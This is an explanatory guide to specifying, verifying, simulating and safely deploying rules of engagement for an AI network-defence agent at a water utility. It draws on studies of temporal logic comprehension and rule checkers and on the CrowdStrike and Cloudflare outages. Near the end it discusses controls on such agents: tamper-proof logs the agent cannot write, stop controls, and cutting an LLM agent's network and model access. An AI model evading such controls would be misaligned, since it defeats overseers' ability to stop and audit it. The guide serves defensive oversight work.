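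Participants saw some rules as formulas, others as indented English and others as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result. The 13 people who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, tended to do somewhat better. However, they were as confident when wrong as when right, so a programmer's confidence in a rule isn't much of a guide to whether it is correct.

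A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people do better when they have to draw example routes before answering. The study divided most of its 55 participants into three groups. One group answered without drawing, one drew routes first, and one drew routes and learned immediately whether each obeyed the rules.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
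|---|---|---|
| Only answered | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but each group had fewer than 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The overall average of 65% isn't an improvement on the earlier 45%, because this time there were only two possible answers and guessing would have scored 50%.

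These rates won't carry over to the utility. Most participants were members of the public with a few minutes' training, whereas the plant engineer knows his plant and has to live with the result. The rules were also longer than R2, with between 17 and 97 symbols. But training doesn't remove the problem, as Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found in *Little Tricky Logic*, a study of people who had learned linear temporal logic. They used a first round with 90 students to collect likely misunderstandings, then tested for them in three more rounds:

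| Participants | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

One of the formulas that people misread was `Red U Green`, which describes lights on a panel. The U stands for "until", and the formula means that the red light stays on until the green light comes on, which must eventually happen. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 wrongly thought that the green light might never come on.

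At the utility, somebody might write part of R3 as `connected U confirmed`, meaning that a server stays connected until the duty manager confirms. If the duty manager never confirms, the agent breaks this rule by leaving the server alone, even though the IT manager wanted it to do that. Some participants also believed that red had to go off when green came on. Somebody who believed this would think the formula forces the agent to isolate the server as soon as the duty manager confirms.

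People most often left out "always" when writing formulas. R5's formula starts with □, the symbol for "always". Without it, the rule applies only to the first moment of the agent's log and allows the agent to wipe any machine after that.

Siu and colleagues later reanalysed the data on lights and found the same bias towards accepting a match. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues extended the surveys to a version of the logic for sequences that end, and again found mistakes among experts.

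Newer tools are meant to make formulas easier to read. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses language models to show which words in the requirement each part of a formula came from, and discusses software that draws formulas as timelines. Both ideas seem sensible, but they may not help in practice. Putting the rules into English also seemed sensible, and it didn't measurably help the capture-the-flag players.

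### Five checks on the set of rules

Checking for consistency is easier to automate. LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that Kolyakov and colleagues built for rules in the "when, then, unless" form, translates the rules into logic and passes them to a solver. To test whether a rule is redundant, for example, the tool searches for a situation that breaks that rule but obeys all the others. The rule is redundant if no such situation exists.

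The tool makes five such checks. Nobody seems to have run it on a defence agent's rules, but applying its definitions to R1–R5 by hand, with default deny, gives these results:

| Check | What it looks for | Result for R1–R5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable conflict | A rule that can never apply without something breaking a rule | None |
| Conflict in some situations | Rules that work together until a particular situation arises | R1 and R4, at the 21st infected workstation within ten minutes |
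| Over-restriction | Something the experts want that the rules make impossible | The agent can't reconnect a workstation after a false alarm |
| Insufficiency | Something the experts want to prevent that the rules allow | An infected server can stay connected all night |
| Redundancy | A rule whose removal would change nothing | R2 |

The experts had already settled the conflict between R1 and R4 by giving R4 precedence. But if nobody puts that decision into the formal rules, they still look like this:

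```
R1: when WorkstationInfected
    then Isolate within 1 minutes

R4: when WorkstationInfected and recentIsolations >= 20
    then not Isolate within 1 minutes
```

The solver would report a conflict when `recentIsolations` is 20. Adding the exception "unless recentIsolations >= 20 then AlertDutyManager" to R1 would fix this. The agent supplies the count, so this check wouldn't detect a faulty counter.

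R3 causes no conflict when the duty manager is absent. The agent asks for confirmation, nobody answers, and the infected server stays connected without breaking any rule. The insufficiency check can find this only if somebody has listed "an infected server stays connected for an hour" as a harm to prevent. The notation has a word for the repair, "otherwise", which introduces a fallback when a deadline passes:

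```
when ServerInfected
then DutyManagerAnswers within 10 minutes
otherwise CallDeputy within 5 minutes
```

The utility still has to choose the deputy and decide what happens if the deputy doesn't answer either.

Another possible harm is that nobody can take calls about burst pipes. If the emergency phone desk has 12 workstations, R4 lets the agent isolate all of them at once, because 12 is below the limit of 20. The head of customer service asked for the limit to keep those phones working, but R4 counts every workstation the same.

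The over-restriction check similarly needs a list of actions the agent should be able to take. Reconnecting a machine is easy to forget, because the experts spent their time discussing when to disconnect one. Under default deny, the agent also has no permission to copy a machine's memory, even though R5 requires a copy before any wipe.

Redundancy findings need the most caution. Somebody might delete R2 because default deny already blocks the same actions. But the check covers only the current rules, and R2 guards against a permission that somebody may add later.

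*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* recommends resolving unavoidable conflicts first, then conflicts in particular situations, then insufficiency and over-restriction, and redundancy last. The order matters because the later checks skip any situation in which no behaviour can satisfy the rules. While R1 and R4 conflict, for example, the tool would miss any harm involving a 21st infected workstation.

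Somebody also has to specify how the words in the rules are related, even when they aren't synonyms. In an example from the same paper, one rule makes a device mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another makes it send the user a warning. The checker finds no conflict until somebody specifies that the device can't do both. The same would happen if the utility added a rule to back up every infected workstation to the backup server, which the agent can't do once R1 has cut the workstation's connections.

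### Explaining a conflict to the people who can settle it

A solver reports a conflict between rules by giving an example situation, which may be hard to read. The first version of LEGOS-SLEEC listed every measurement at every moment, and the projects in its collection had 25 measurements on average. Kolyakov and colleagues changed it to show only the measurements that appear in the conflicting rules, which removed more than 80% of the values in their test cases. When the rules allow a harm, the tool now also lists the rules that involve the same events.

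A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each tried both versions, and all four were faster with the new one. But each person used the two versions on different cases, and the new version also completed words automatically, so the clearer explanations may account for only part of the speedup. The list of related rules helped when it was short, but when it contained nine rules, people were reading almost the whole rulebook.

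*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes using a language model to explain the output of an older checker, which is a string of events and clock ticks. The model writes a short account of what goes wrong, names the two rules involved and suggests two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried it on rule sets with four planted problems. With the model's help, both groups fixed all four, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. Without it, each group fixed two in the 25 minutes allowed.

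This result is encouraging but anecdotal, because it comes from only two groups. The measure of success is also a concern, because a group finished when the checker found no more conflicts, and the tool may suggest removing a rule to get there. Deleting R4, for example, would end its conflict with R1, but the agent could then disconnect the whole office. Both the analyst and the head of customer service should therefore see the model's explanation, so that they can judge whether a repair gives up something they need.

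### Checking by example

People seem to judge concrete cases better than they judge rules. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK around this idea. It works like this:

1. A language model drafts several versions of the rule, typically about four.
2. Software finds concrete cases on which the versions disagree.
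3. The expert accepts or rejects each case, or marks it "unsure".
4. A version that disagrees with the expert twice drops out.
5. The process repeats until one version remains or none does.

R4 shows why this helps. A language model might reasonably produce four versions of it:

| What the agent has done and now plans | At most 20 in any ten minutes | At most 20 in each period on the clock (02:00, 02:10 and so on) | At most 20 isolated at any one time | Fewer than 20 in any ten minutes |
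|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated 19 at 02:09, plans one more at 02:09 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Isolated 20 at 02:09, plans one more at 02:11 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Isolated 20 at 02:09, all still isolated, plans one more at 02:25 | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

Each version gives a different set of answers, so three cases are enough to tell the versions apart. The head of customer service can answer the cases without reading any of the versions.

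She might unexpectedly refuse in the last case. She asked for the limit because the office can't answer its calls with more than about 20 workstations missing, and at 02:25 the first 20 are still missing. If she refuses, the formal version that matches her answers will differ from the one that matches R4's wording. That would mean R4 was translated faithfully but was wrong to begin with, an error that comparing the formal rule with R4 would not have revealed.

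Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on access-control policies, which resemble R2 and R3. They recruited participants online, 50 for each method, all with programming experience. Each problem had one correct policy, one that allowed too much, one that allowed too little, and one that allowed too much in some cases and too little in others.

| Problem | Chose by reading the policies | Judged cases, policies visible | Judged cases, policies hidden |
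|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Network equipment | 46% | 60% | 64% |

The improvement is clear for the accounts and borderline for the grades, but it could be chance for the network equipment. Judging cases works better than reading policies, but about a third of the participants who judged cases still didn't end up with the correct policy, so one person's judgments aren't enough for a rule that matters.

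PICK's failures may be safer, though. People who judged cases were two to four times as likely to reject every policy, whereas those who read the policies usually settled on a wrong one. Prasad and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test its significance. In a separate test where none of the candidate patterns for calendar dates was correct, 66–70% of the people who judged cases noticed, compared with 26% of those who read the patterns. If a defence agent ends up with no permission, default deny blocks the action and somebody has to look again, which is usually better than a permission that is slightly too broad.

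They also tried PICK on temporal logic. People who were not assumed to know the logic found the right formula 56% of the time, while trained people in the two earlier survey projects had written the right one 43% and 44% of the time. The comparison favours PICK, because its users chose from a list that always included the right answer, while the trained people had to write the formula themselves. Most of the advantage also came from one of the three problems. Even so, PICK's users did this well without reading a formula.

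*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a newer method that generates the versions without a language model. Software lists every formula up to a certain size, sometimes millions of them, then shows the user sequences of events that some of the remaining formulas allow and others forbid. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up the next. The method found this rule after 16 questions when the user hinted that a delivery should follow each pickup, and after 20 without the hint. Across 36 rules, it needed an average of 6.2 questions beyond the first ten, or 2.5 when it showed only sequences that could happen in a given setting.

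The "user" in these tests was a program that always accepted or rejected the sequences correctly. Some tests included wrong hints, but these never kept the method from finding the rule as long as they affected only the order in which it tried the formulas. A person will sometimes give a wrong answer, and because the method discards every formula that disagrees with an answer, one mistake can permanently eliminate the right rule. Prasad and colleagues had this problem in their pilot studies, where many people ended up with no versions left when a single disagreement was enough to eliminate one. This happened noticeably less often once they required two disagreements. Roy and Huang's method would probably need similar tolerance before a plant engineer could use it.

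Neither method will find a gap that all the versions share. If every version of R3 leaves out the absent duty manager, no case about an absent manager will distinguish them, so the software has no reason to show one. Experts should therefore add cases of their own. The most useful are near misses, pairs that differ in one fact but should get different answers:

| Rule | Allow | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
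| R1 | Isolate a workstation when the detector's confidence is just above the threshold | The same, just below the threshold |
| R2 and R3 | Isolate an office server that the duty manager has confirmed | Isolate a control server that the duty manager has confirmed |
| R3 | Isolate the billing server after the manager confirms the billing server | Isolate the mail server after the manager confirms the billing server |
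| R5, once a rule permits wiping | Wipe a machine after a complete copy of its memory | Wipe it after a copy that failed halfway |

A program can run these cases through the formal rules in seconds and list every answer that differs from the expert's. The expert should answer before seeing the checker's decisions, because people in the reading studies readily accepted whatever they were shown. Each allowed case matters as much as its refused partner, because a checker that refused everything would get every case in the right-hand column right.

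### Trial runs in a simulator

A case tests one decision, but an agent makes hundreds of decisions over a whole night, and they affect each other. A simulator can play out that night without harming anybody. Researchers most often use CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges. It contains a network, a scripted attacker, simulated users and one or more defence agents. The utility could put its rule checker between the agent and the simulated network and watch what happens.

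The most useful trials would include failures. The utility could make the detector report all 400 workstations as infected, simulate a duty manager who doesn't answer, or list a control server in the inventory as an office workstation. In the last trial, the checker would let the agent isolate the control server and would record no violation. The simulator stores what each machine really is, so it could reveal the mistake.

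What a trial can show depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real network. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, collected advice from a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. They separate two sources of error. The simulated machines, users and attackers may behave unlike real ones, and the simulator may also give the agent unrealistic information, actions, timing or scores. Several of their warnings apply directly to the utility's rules:

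| Shortcut in a simulator | Effect on a trial of the rules |
|---|---|
| The agent knows for certain which machines the attacker controls | R1 never isolates a healthy workstation, so R4 seems unnecessary |
| No realistic users | Disconnecting the phone desk seems to cost nothing |
| Everybody acts in turn, and every action takes one step | "Any ten minutes" has no clear meaning, and the duty manager is never slow |
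| The attacker always follows the same plan | The rules may work only against that plan |

Hicks and colleagues report that several research groups found fundamental problems in the CAGE 2 version of CybORG, and one group released a corrected edition. The developers of a rival simulator had tried to extend the CAGE 2 version but gave up, partly because its network layout was hard to change and its attacker behaved poorly. A utility with pumps and chlorine dosing would need to change the layout a great deal.

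Scores can mislead even when the simulator works as designed. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, November 2026) audits the fourth CAGE challenge. In this challenge, one action can occupy an agent for several steps. If the agent receives another order in the meantime, the simulator drops it without an error message. If the dropped order was to restore a machine, the simulator still deducts a point, and the challenge's published list of rewards and penalties doesn't mention this.

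The two leading defence agents avoid the penalty by checking whether they are busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check in one of them, H-MARL Expert, its score fell by 146 points, more than its entire original loss, even though it carried out exactly the same actions at every step. In another test, a simple rule-based defender was right about which machines to restore 65% of the time, compared with 46% for the other leading agent, KEEP. The rule-based defender still scored 333 points worse than KEEP, almost entirely because it kept sending orders to busy agents.

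Scores also vary by chance. Two runs of the same agent, each averaged over 100 simulated attacks, differed by up to 14.9 points, while fewer than five points separate first and second place on the challenge's leaderboard. An organisation that used such scores to choose between two sets of rules could easily be choosing at random. The audit covers only CAGE 4, so other simulators may not have these faults.

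Hicks and colleagues recommend measuring what happens to the system, such as which machines the attacker reaches and where the agent acts most. A trial of rules should use measures like these instead of the score. Rice and colleagues built a recorder that shows how to collect them. At each step, it can store the actions ordered, the actions the simulator carried out and the true state of the network. With all three, the utility could count how many workstations the agent isolated in any ten minutes and how many of those were healthy, and check whether anybody could still answer the phones. A count of orders alone would include those the simulator dropped.

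The number of trials also limits the conclusion. If the agent breaks no rule in 100 independent runs, it could still break a rule in up to about 3% of runs, at the 95% confidence level. That figure applies only to the attacks, users and failures included in the simulator.

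## Putting rules into service, handling gaps and making changes

In its first week at the water utility, the defence agent finds a workstation sending data to an unfamiliar internet address. It isolates the workstation under R1, then plans to block the address at the firewall so that no other machine can reach it. None of the five rules covers blocking an address. The trial runs didn't reveal this gap because the simulated attacker never sent any data out. The rule checker still has to handle the planned action.

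### When no rule matches

When no rule covers an action, the checker can by default block it, allow it or ask a person. If the default is to ask, it needs a time limit and a set outcome if nobody answers, as does any rule that requires confirmation.

Blocking is the usual choice, and REGARD also blocks. The six-agency guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, similarly recommends that agents stop and escalate to a human reviewer when they are uncertain. This does little harm if the reviewer answers quickly. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, from December 2026, cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached. A half-hour time limit would often expire after the intruder had reached other systems. Ten minutes seems more reasonable,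 although some intruders are much faster than the average.

The outcome for silence depends on what each mistake would cost. The online shop's threshold compared acting at once with waiting for a person. If nobody answers, the comparison is between acting and not acting at all. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *L* the loss that acting prevents if it is real, and *D* the damage that acting does if it isn't. (The shop's formula used *D* for the attacker's damage.) On average, not acting costs *p* × *L* and acting costs (1 − *p*) × *D*. Rearranged as before, acting pays when:

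*p* > *D* / (*L* + *D*)

If acting would prevent a loss of £200,000, the thresholds are:

| Damage of acting wrongly (*D*) | Acting pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| £20,000 | 9% |
| £200,000 | 50% |
| £2 million | 91% |

Suppose the agent is 50% sure of an alert on a machine from the top row and of another on a machine from the bottom row. These are the average losses under three defaults:

| Default | Cheap machine | Expensive machine | Total |
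|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | £10,000 | £1,000,000 | £1,010,000 |
| Block everything | £100,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| Allow on the cheap machine, block on the expensive one | £10,000 | £100,000 | £110,000 |

With one workstation and one control server, blocking is a much better single default than allowing. But if alerts are equally common on all machines, allowing does less harm on average once there are more than ten workstations for every control server. The utility has 400 workstations and only a few control servers, so a single default chosen to minimise average harm would let the agent cut off the chlorine dosing. Setting a separate default for each group of machines avoids this.

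### How sure the detector really is

The probability *p* that a raw alert is a real attack is often far below even the 9% threshold. Cisco reported that its detection tools raised 179 incidents at a company event in 2026, and that an AI agent dismissed 176 as false positives and passed three to analysts as suspicious. If all three were real attacks, *p* was 1.7%. With £200,000 at stake, acting on every incident would pay only if a wrong action cost less than about £3,400.

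At the other extreme, Microsoft puts the precision of the detectors behind its automatic containment at 99% or higher, meaning that at most one containment in a hundred is a mistake. At 99%, acting is worthwhile unless a mistaken containment does more than 99 times the harm that a correct one prevents. Both figures come from vendors describing their own products. An average can also hide poor precision on some types of machine. Suppose a detector is right about 990 of 1,000 machines, but eight of its ten errors are among the 20 unusual servers in the group. For those servers, *p* is only 60%.

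An automated agent can make a high-stakes decision on little evidence. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a research agent that trained on 14 days of network traffic and reads six packet counts before it decides whether to reboot a live industrial process. A plant engineer would want to know how often those counts are wrong before agreeing to any reboot threshold.

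### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the damage that acting does when the alert is real. Isolating a billing server, for example, stops the bills whether or not an intruder is on it. If acting does damage *D* either way, it is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *D* / *L*. For the cheap machine, the threshold barely moves, from 9% to 10%. For the expensive one, the threshold is 10, which no probability can reach, so acting is never worthwhile. Whoever estimates *L* should therefore subtract the disruption that a correct action would cause.

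The formula also treats every alert separately, but losing 400 workstations at once is much worse than losing one on each of 400 days. The utility therefore needs R4 however good its detector looks on average. Some losses don't belong in the formula. It could include a figure for contaminated drinking water, but the plant engineer would be right to refuse to set one and to insist on a ban.

For actions that no rule mentions, the utility might settle on these defaults:

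| Planned action | Ask the duty manager? | If nobody answers in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible action on an office workstation | Yes | Allow |
| Reversible action on a server outside the plant | Yes | Block |
| Anything that nobody can undo, such as deleting a file | Yes | Block |
| Anything on a control server | No, but alert the plant engineer | Block at once |
| An action or machine missing from the utility's lists | Yes | Block |

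The last row matters because nobody can estimate *D* for an unlisted action. Blocking the unfamiliar address at the firewall would affect every machine on the network, so it belongs in the same category as actions on the servers. If the duty manager is asleep, the address stays reachable. The analyst can propose a rule for this action in the morning.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The best-documented failures of defensive rules in service are those security companies describe in reports on their own outages. These rules told software which attacks to look for, so they weren't rules of engagement. But people wrote them, software validated them, and a distribution system sent them to working machines, as would happen with a defence agent's rules.

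CrowdStrike sells a program, called a sensor, that looks for attacks on Windows computers. Its engineers describe each new attack by filling in a template, and the sensor compares the filled-in fields with activity on the computer. In February 2024, the company added a template for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate with each other. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template defined 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

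This did no harm for five months, because every rule had a wildcard in the twenty-first field and the sensor never had to read the missing value. On 19 July, the company released a rule with a specific entry in that field. The sensor tried to read a twenty-first value and read memory past the end of its list. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. The Hacker News (2024) reported that millions of devices were crippled. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

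Several checks had missed the mismatch. The validator compared the new rule with the template's definition, which also had 21 fields, so the rule passed. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field. REGARD's demonstration had the same weakness, because its only test address was the one that the program replaced with an asterisk.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made its build tools compare the two counts. It also added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. Its tests now put a specific entry in every field, and it tests each new rule in the component that will run it. It releases new rules in stages, and customers can choose when and where to receive them. A customer with a defence agent should want the same choice, since a vendor's update could otherwise change what the agent does without anyone at the utility approving it.

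### Cloudflare, July 2019

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites and filters out attacks. On 2 July 2019, one of its engineers released a new firewall rule against cross-site scripting. The rule contained a badly written search pattern, which within minutes used up the processing power of the machines that handle Cloudflare's web traffic worldwide. Visitors to customers' sites saw error pages for 27 minutes. At the worst point, traffic fell by 82%, according to Cloudflare.

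The core of the pattern was `.*.*=.*`, which means "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". If one way of dividing the text between the first two "anythings" fails, the software goes back and tries another. The number of steps grows much faster than the length of the text. Graham-Cumming (2019) reports in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, and matching "x=" followed by twenty x's takes 555.

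Cloudflare had released the rule in "simulate" mode, which records what a rule would have done without blocking anything. The software still has to run the rule's pattern to produce that record.

The company's tests sent a huge number of web requests through the firewall to check that it blocked attacks and let normal traffic through, but they didn't measure processing time. A few weeks earlier, engineers had also mistakenly removed a safeguard against runaway patterns while trying to reduce the firewall's use of processing power. Cloudflare released its software in stages, but its procedures allowed firewall rules to go everywhere within seconds so that it could respond quickly to new attacks.

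Cloudflare restored the safeguard, inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules for similar patterns and added timing to its tests. It planned to switch to matching software with a guaranteed limit on running time. It also decided to release rules in stages, except in response to active attacks.

### Cloudflare, December 2025

Six years later, the company was still sending some changes everywhere at once. On 5 December 2025, it was protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) gave this sequence of events:

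1. Engineers began to increase the amount of each web request that the firewall could examine, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. They released this change gradually.
2. They noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers decided to turn it off.
3. They did so with a killswitch, a mechanism for disabling a misbehaving rule quickly. It took effect across the whole network within seconds.
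4. The rule they disabled was one that runs a second set of rules. Nobody had ever used the killswitch on a rule like that. The older version of Cloudflare's software skipped the second set as intended, then looked for its results, found nothing and failed.

For roughly 25 minutes, the fault affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. It had been in the code for years. The engineers had followed the standard killswitch procedure, but no one had tested this combination of killswitch and rule.

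The lesson about urgency differs slightly from the one in 2019. The urgent change was the larger size limit, and it went out gradually. The change that caused the outage disabled a tool that nobody needed that morning, so it could have waited. An organisation with a fast route for emergencies should require each change that uses it to be urgent in itself, not just part of the response to an emergency.

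CrowdStrike's rule crashed the software that read it, Cloudflare's 2019 rule used too much processing power, and the 2025 outage came from switching a rule off. None of these outages came from a rule allowing or blocking the wrong thing, so comparing the rules with what their writers meant would not have caught the problems. The utility also has to test whether the checker keeps working when it loads, runs and removes each rule.

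### Failures in 2026

No company seems to have published a report of an outage caused by an AI defence agent's own decision. This is only weak evidence that such agents are safe, because few organisations give them much freedom and a company may record a bad decision as an ordinary false alarm.

Automated defences with less freedom went wrong in 2026. After an update on 30 April, a faulty detection rule caused Microsoft Defender to report legitimate DigiCert root certificates as malware. Computers use these certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. The rule had permission to act, and in some cases Defender removed the certificates, according to *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026). Defender also wrongly flagged links to Google searches, a fault that Microsoft marked as resolved on 2 September, according to TechSpot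 (2026).

*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that banks and the National Security Agency told Congress that updates meant to protect against AI-assisted attacks had triggered the large American outages of November 2026. Both this article and *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) report that AI had found the weaknesses but people had rushed out the repairs. The outages are therefore evidence about hurried changes rather than defence agents.

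The most detailed public account of automatic isolation in 2026 is Microsoft's report of a success at QNET, a direct-selling company. Defender isolated a workstation under attack 128 seconds after the first serious alert, and combining evidence took 102 of those seconds. Microsoft limits this response to workstations, and each isolation ends automatically after a set time. A single case chosen by the vendor can't show how often Defender isolates a healthy machine.

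### Observing without acting

The utility can start with a trial of a few weeks in which the agent plans actions and the checker decides on them, but none are carried out. Microsoft tests its detectors in a similar audit mode before release. The trial log would have revealed the missing firewall rule before the gap left the address reachable while the duty manager slept. It would also show how many workstations R1 would have isolated, and the analyst could check how many of them were healthy.

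A few weeks aren't enough to measure *p*, though. To be 95% confident that more than 91% of alerts are real, the utility would need to see about 32 real alerts in a row. To be equally confident that more than 99% are real, it would need about 300. At a few real infections a month, the first would take most of a year and the second many years. The utility will have to rely partly on the vendor's data from other customers, and use its own observations to find problems specific to its network, such as an old accounting program that the detector mistakes for malware.

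Observation also can't show the effects of an action. A workstation that the agent would have isolated stays connected and may infect others, so the log may contain more alerts than a live agent would see. Since the 2019 outage began in an observing mode, even observation should start on a few machines.

### Releasing in stages

In 2019, Cloudflare released its ordinary software first to a location that served only employees, then to some non-paying customers, then to three test locations with a mixture of customers, and finally to everyone. The utility could start with the IT department's 10 workstations, then add an office of 40, and then expand to all 400, with the emergency phone desk last. At each stage, the agent might ask before isolating any machine for the first week and act alone after that.

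Before a stage begins, the analyst and the process owner should write down what would make them return to an earlier stage. For example, they might go back if the automated defence isolates healthy machines twice in a week. The FBI suggests choosing an everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill, and repeating it after each test of a protection to confirm that the service still works.

Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC advises starting experiments with agents in office hours, when more people are available to supervise, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The advice is sensible, but the utility wants the agent mainly for the hours when nobody is there. Success in office hours is therefore only part of the evidence it needs, and someone should supervise the agent for the first few nights.

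Small stages can't test every rule. With 10 workstations, the agent can never reach R4's limit of 20, so nobody might notice if the limit didn't work. The utility could test the limit by setting it to 2 for the first stage and deliberately triggering three false alarms.

Releasing changes slowly is risky when attackers move fast. The FBI cites research which found that attackers start scanning for a new weakness within 15 minutes of its announcement. That is a good reason to send out new descriptions of attacks quickly, but a weaker reason to rush rules of engagement, which mostly depend on the organisation's own machines and staff. A new permission can usually wait a week, but a new ban after an accident may have to go out the same hour. A mistaken ban also normally does less harm than a mistaken permission.

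### Recording which rule decided

A log that records only "blocked" can't distinguish a working ban from a default that happened to give the same result, which is how several of REGARD's faults stayed hidden. Each entry should name the rule and its version, and give the facts that the checker used:

```
02:14:07  isolate ws-213     ALLOWED  R1 v3    confidence 0.97
02:14:09  block 203.0.113.9  ASKED    no rule  duty manager
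02:24:09  block 203.0.113.9  BLOCKED  no rule  no answer in 10 min
```

The entries marked "no rule" show the gaps in coverage, and the analyst can review them every week. The version number shows which rules were in force, so if somebody changes R1 in March, the utility can still explain what the agent did in February. The entry also records the facts the checker used. If those facts list a control server as an office workstation, the analyst can see that the error was in the inventory rather than the rule.

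The agent shouldn't be able to alter this record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to the logs. The checker would then have to write the entries.

The agencies also warn about permissions that a program checks only at startup. An attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is no longer valid. When the utility withdraws a permission, the checker therefore has to discard earlier decisions based on it and recheck actions waiting to run.

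### Stopping and going back

A stop control is useful only if people can reach it during the failure. At 14:02 during a 2019 outage, Cloudflare's engineers proposed shutting down the firewall worldwide, but they didn't manage it until 14:07. The login system for their control panel ran on the network that had failed, and some of them had lost access because they rarely used the panel. Traffic recovered two minutes after the shutdown.

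The same could happen at the utility if the duty manager uses an office workstation to stop the agent and the agent has isolated that workstation. The stop control needs its own connection, and somebody has to practise using it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company had built backup ways into 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 staff. The NCSC adds that ending the program may not be enough to stop an agent built on a language model. The organisation may also have to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model, Turner reports.

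Restoring an earlier version of a rule doesn't undo what the agent did under the later one. If a faulty R1 isolates 20 healthy workstations, restoring the old R1 leaves all 20 disconnected. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* reported that Microsoft's corrected update for the DigiCert mistake also put the certificates back. The utility's log should therefore record how to reverse each action, and the agent needs permission to carry out the reversal. R1–R5 still don't let it reconnect a workstation.

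A time limit on isolation, such as Microsoft's, automatically reconnects a forgotten machine, but it also reconnects an infected one if the analyst hasn't got to it yet. For an office workstation, alerting the analyst an hour before the limit would deal with most of that risk.

### When the checker itself fails

The checker may also receive a damaged rule file or lose its connection to the inventory. When Cloudflare's systems receive a bad update, they now "fail stale" by continuing with the last version that worked. If that isn't possible, they either "fail open" and let traffic through with less protection, or "fail close" and stop it. Engineers choose which for each case.

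Failing open usually makes sense for a web company, since customers would rather have a less protected site than none. A rule checker that failed open would let the agent act with no rules at all, so failing closed is better at the utility. Using the last working version of the rules is better still for most faults, but if the plant engineer added a ban yesterday and the new file is damaged, that version won't contain the ban. The checker should therefore alert somebody that it is using old rules.

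Missing facts can cause as much trouble as missing rules. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how an oversized file disrupted the company's bot-detection system. Visitors got error pages on the newer software, while the older software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers' bot-blocking rules blocked large numbers of real people. The rules worked as written, but zero meant "almost certainly a bot" when it should have meant "unknown". If the inventory can't identify a machine, the utility's checker should record the machine's group as unknown and apply the default for unlisted machines, rather than assume "workstation" because that is the most common group.

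### Changing the rules

A rule can become wrong without anyone editing it. R4 limits the agent to "5% of workstations (20)". If the utility closes an office and keeps 300 workstations, 5% becomes 15, but the formal rule still allows 20. The head of customer service has to decide which number she meant, because she was concerned about the phones, not the percentage.

These changes should prompt a review:

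| Change | What to look at again |
|---|---|
| New, moved or retired machines | Groups, scopes and percentages |
| A duty manager leaves, or night cover ends | Every rule that requires confirmation |
| The vendor adds an action | Permissions and defaults for that action |
| Attackers adopt a new method | Detector thresholds and limits |
| An outage, or a near miss | The rule that decided, and any rule that should have |

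A fixed date is also useful, because nobody announces most small changes. Permissions could expire after a year unless the process owner renews them. Bans shouldn't expire automatically, since a ban that lapses unnoticed is much more dangerous than one that stays in force after it is no longer needed.

Cloudflare has a system like this for its engineering standards. A specialist proposes a practice and explains it in a document. Once approved, the practice becomes a short rule that links to the explanation. Outages lead to new proposals. An AI reviewer checks every change to the company's code against the rules and sends possible violations to a person. The link to the explanation is the part most worth copying, because an engineer who knows why a rule exists can tell when it no longer applies.

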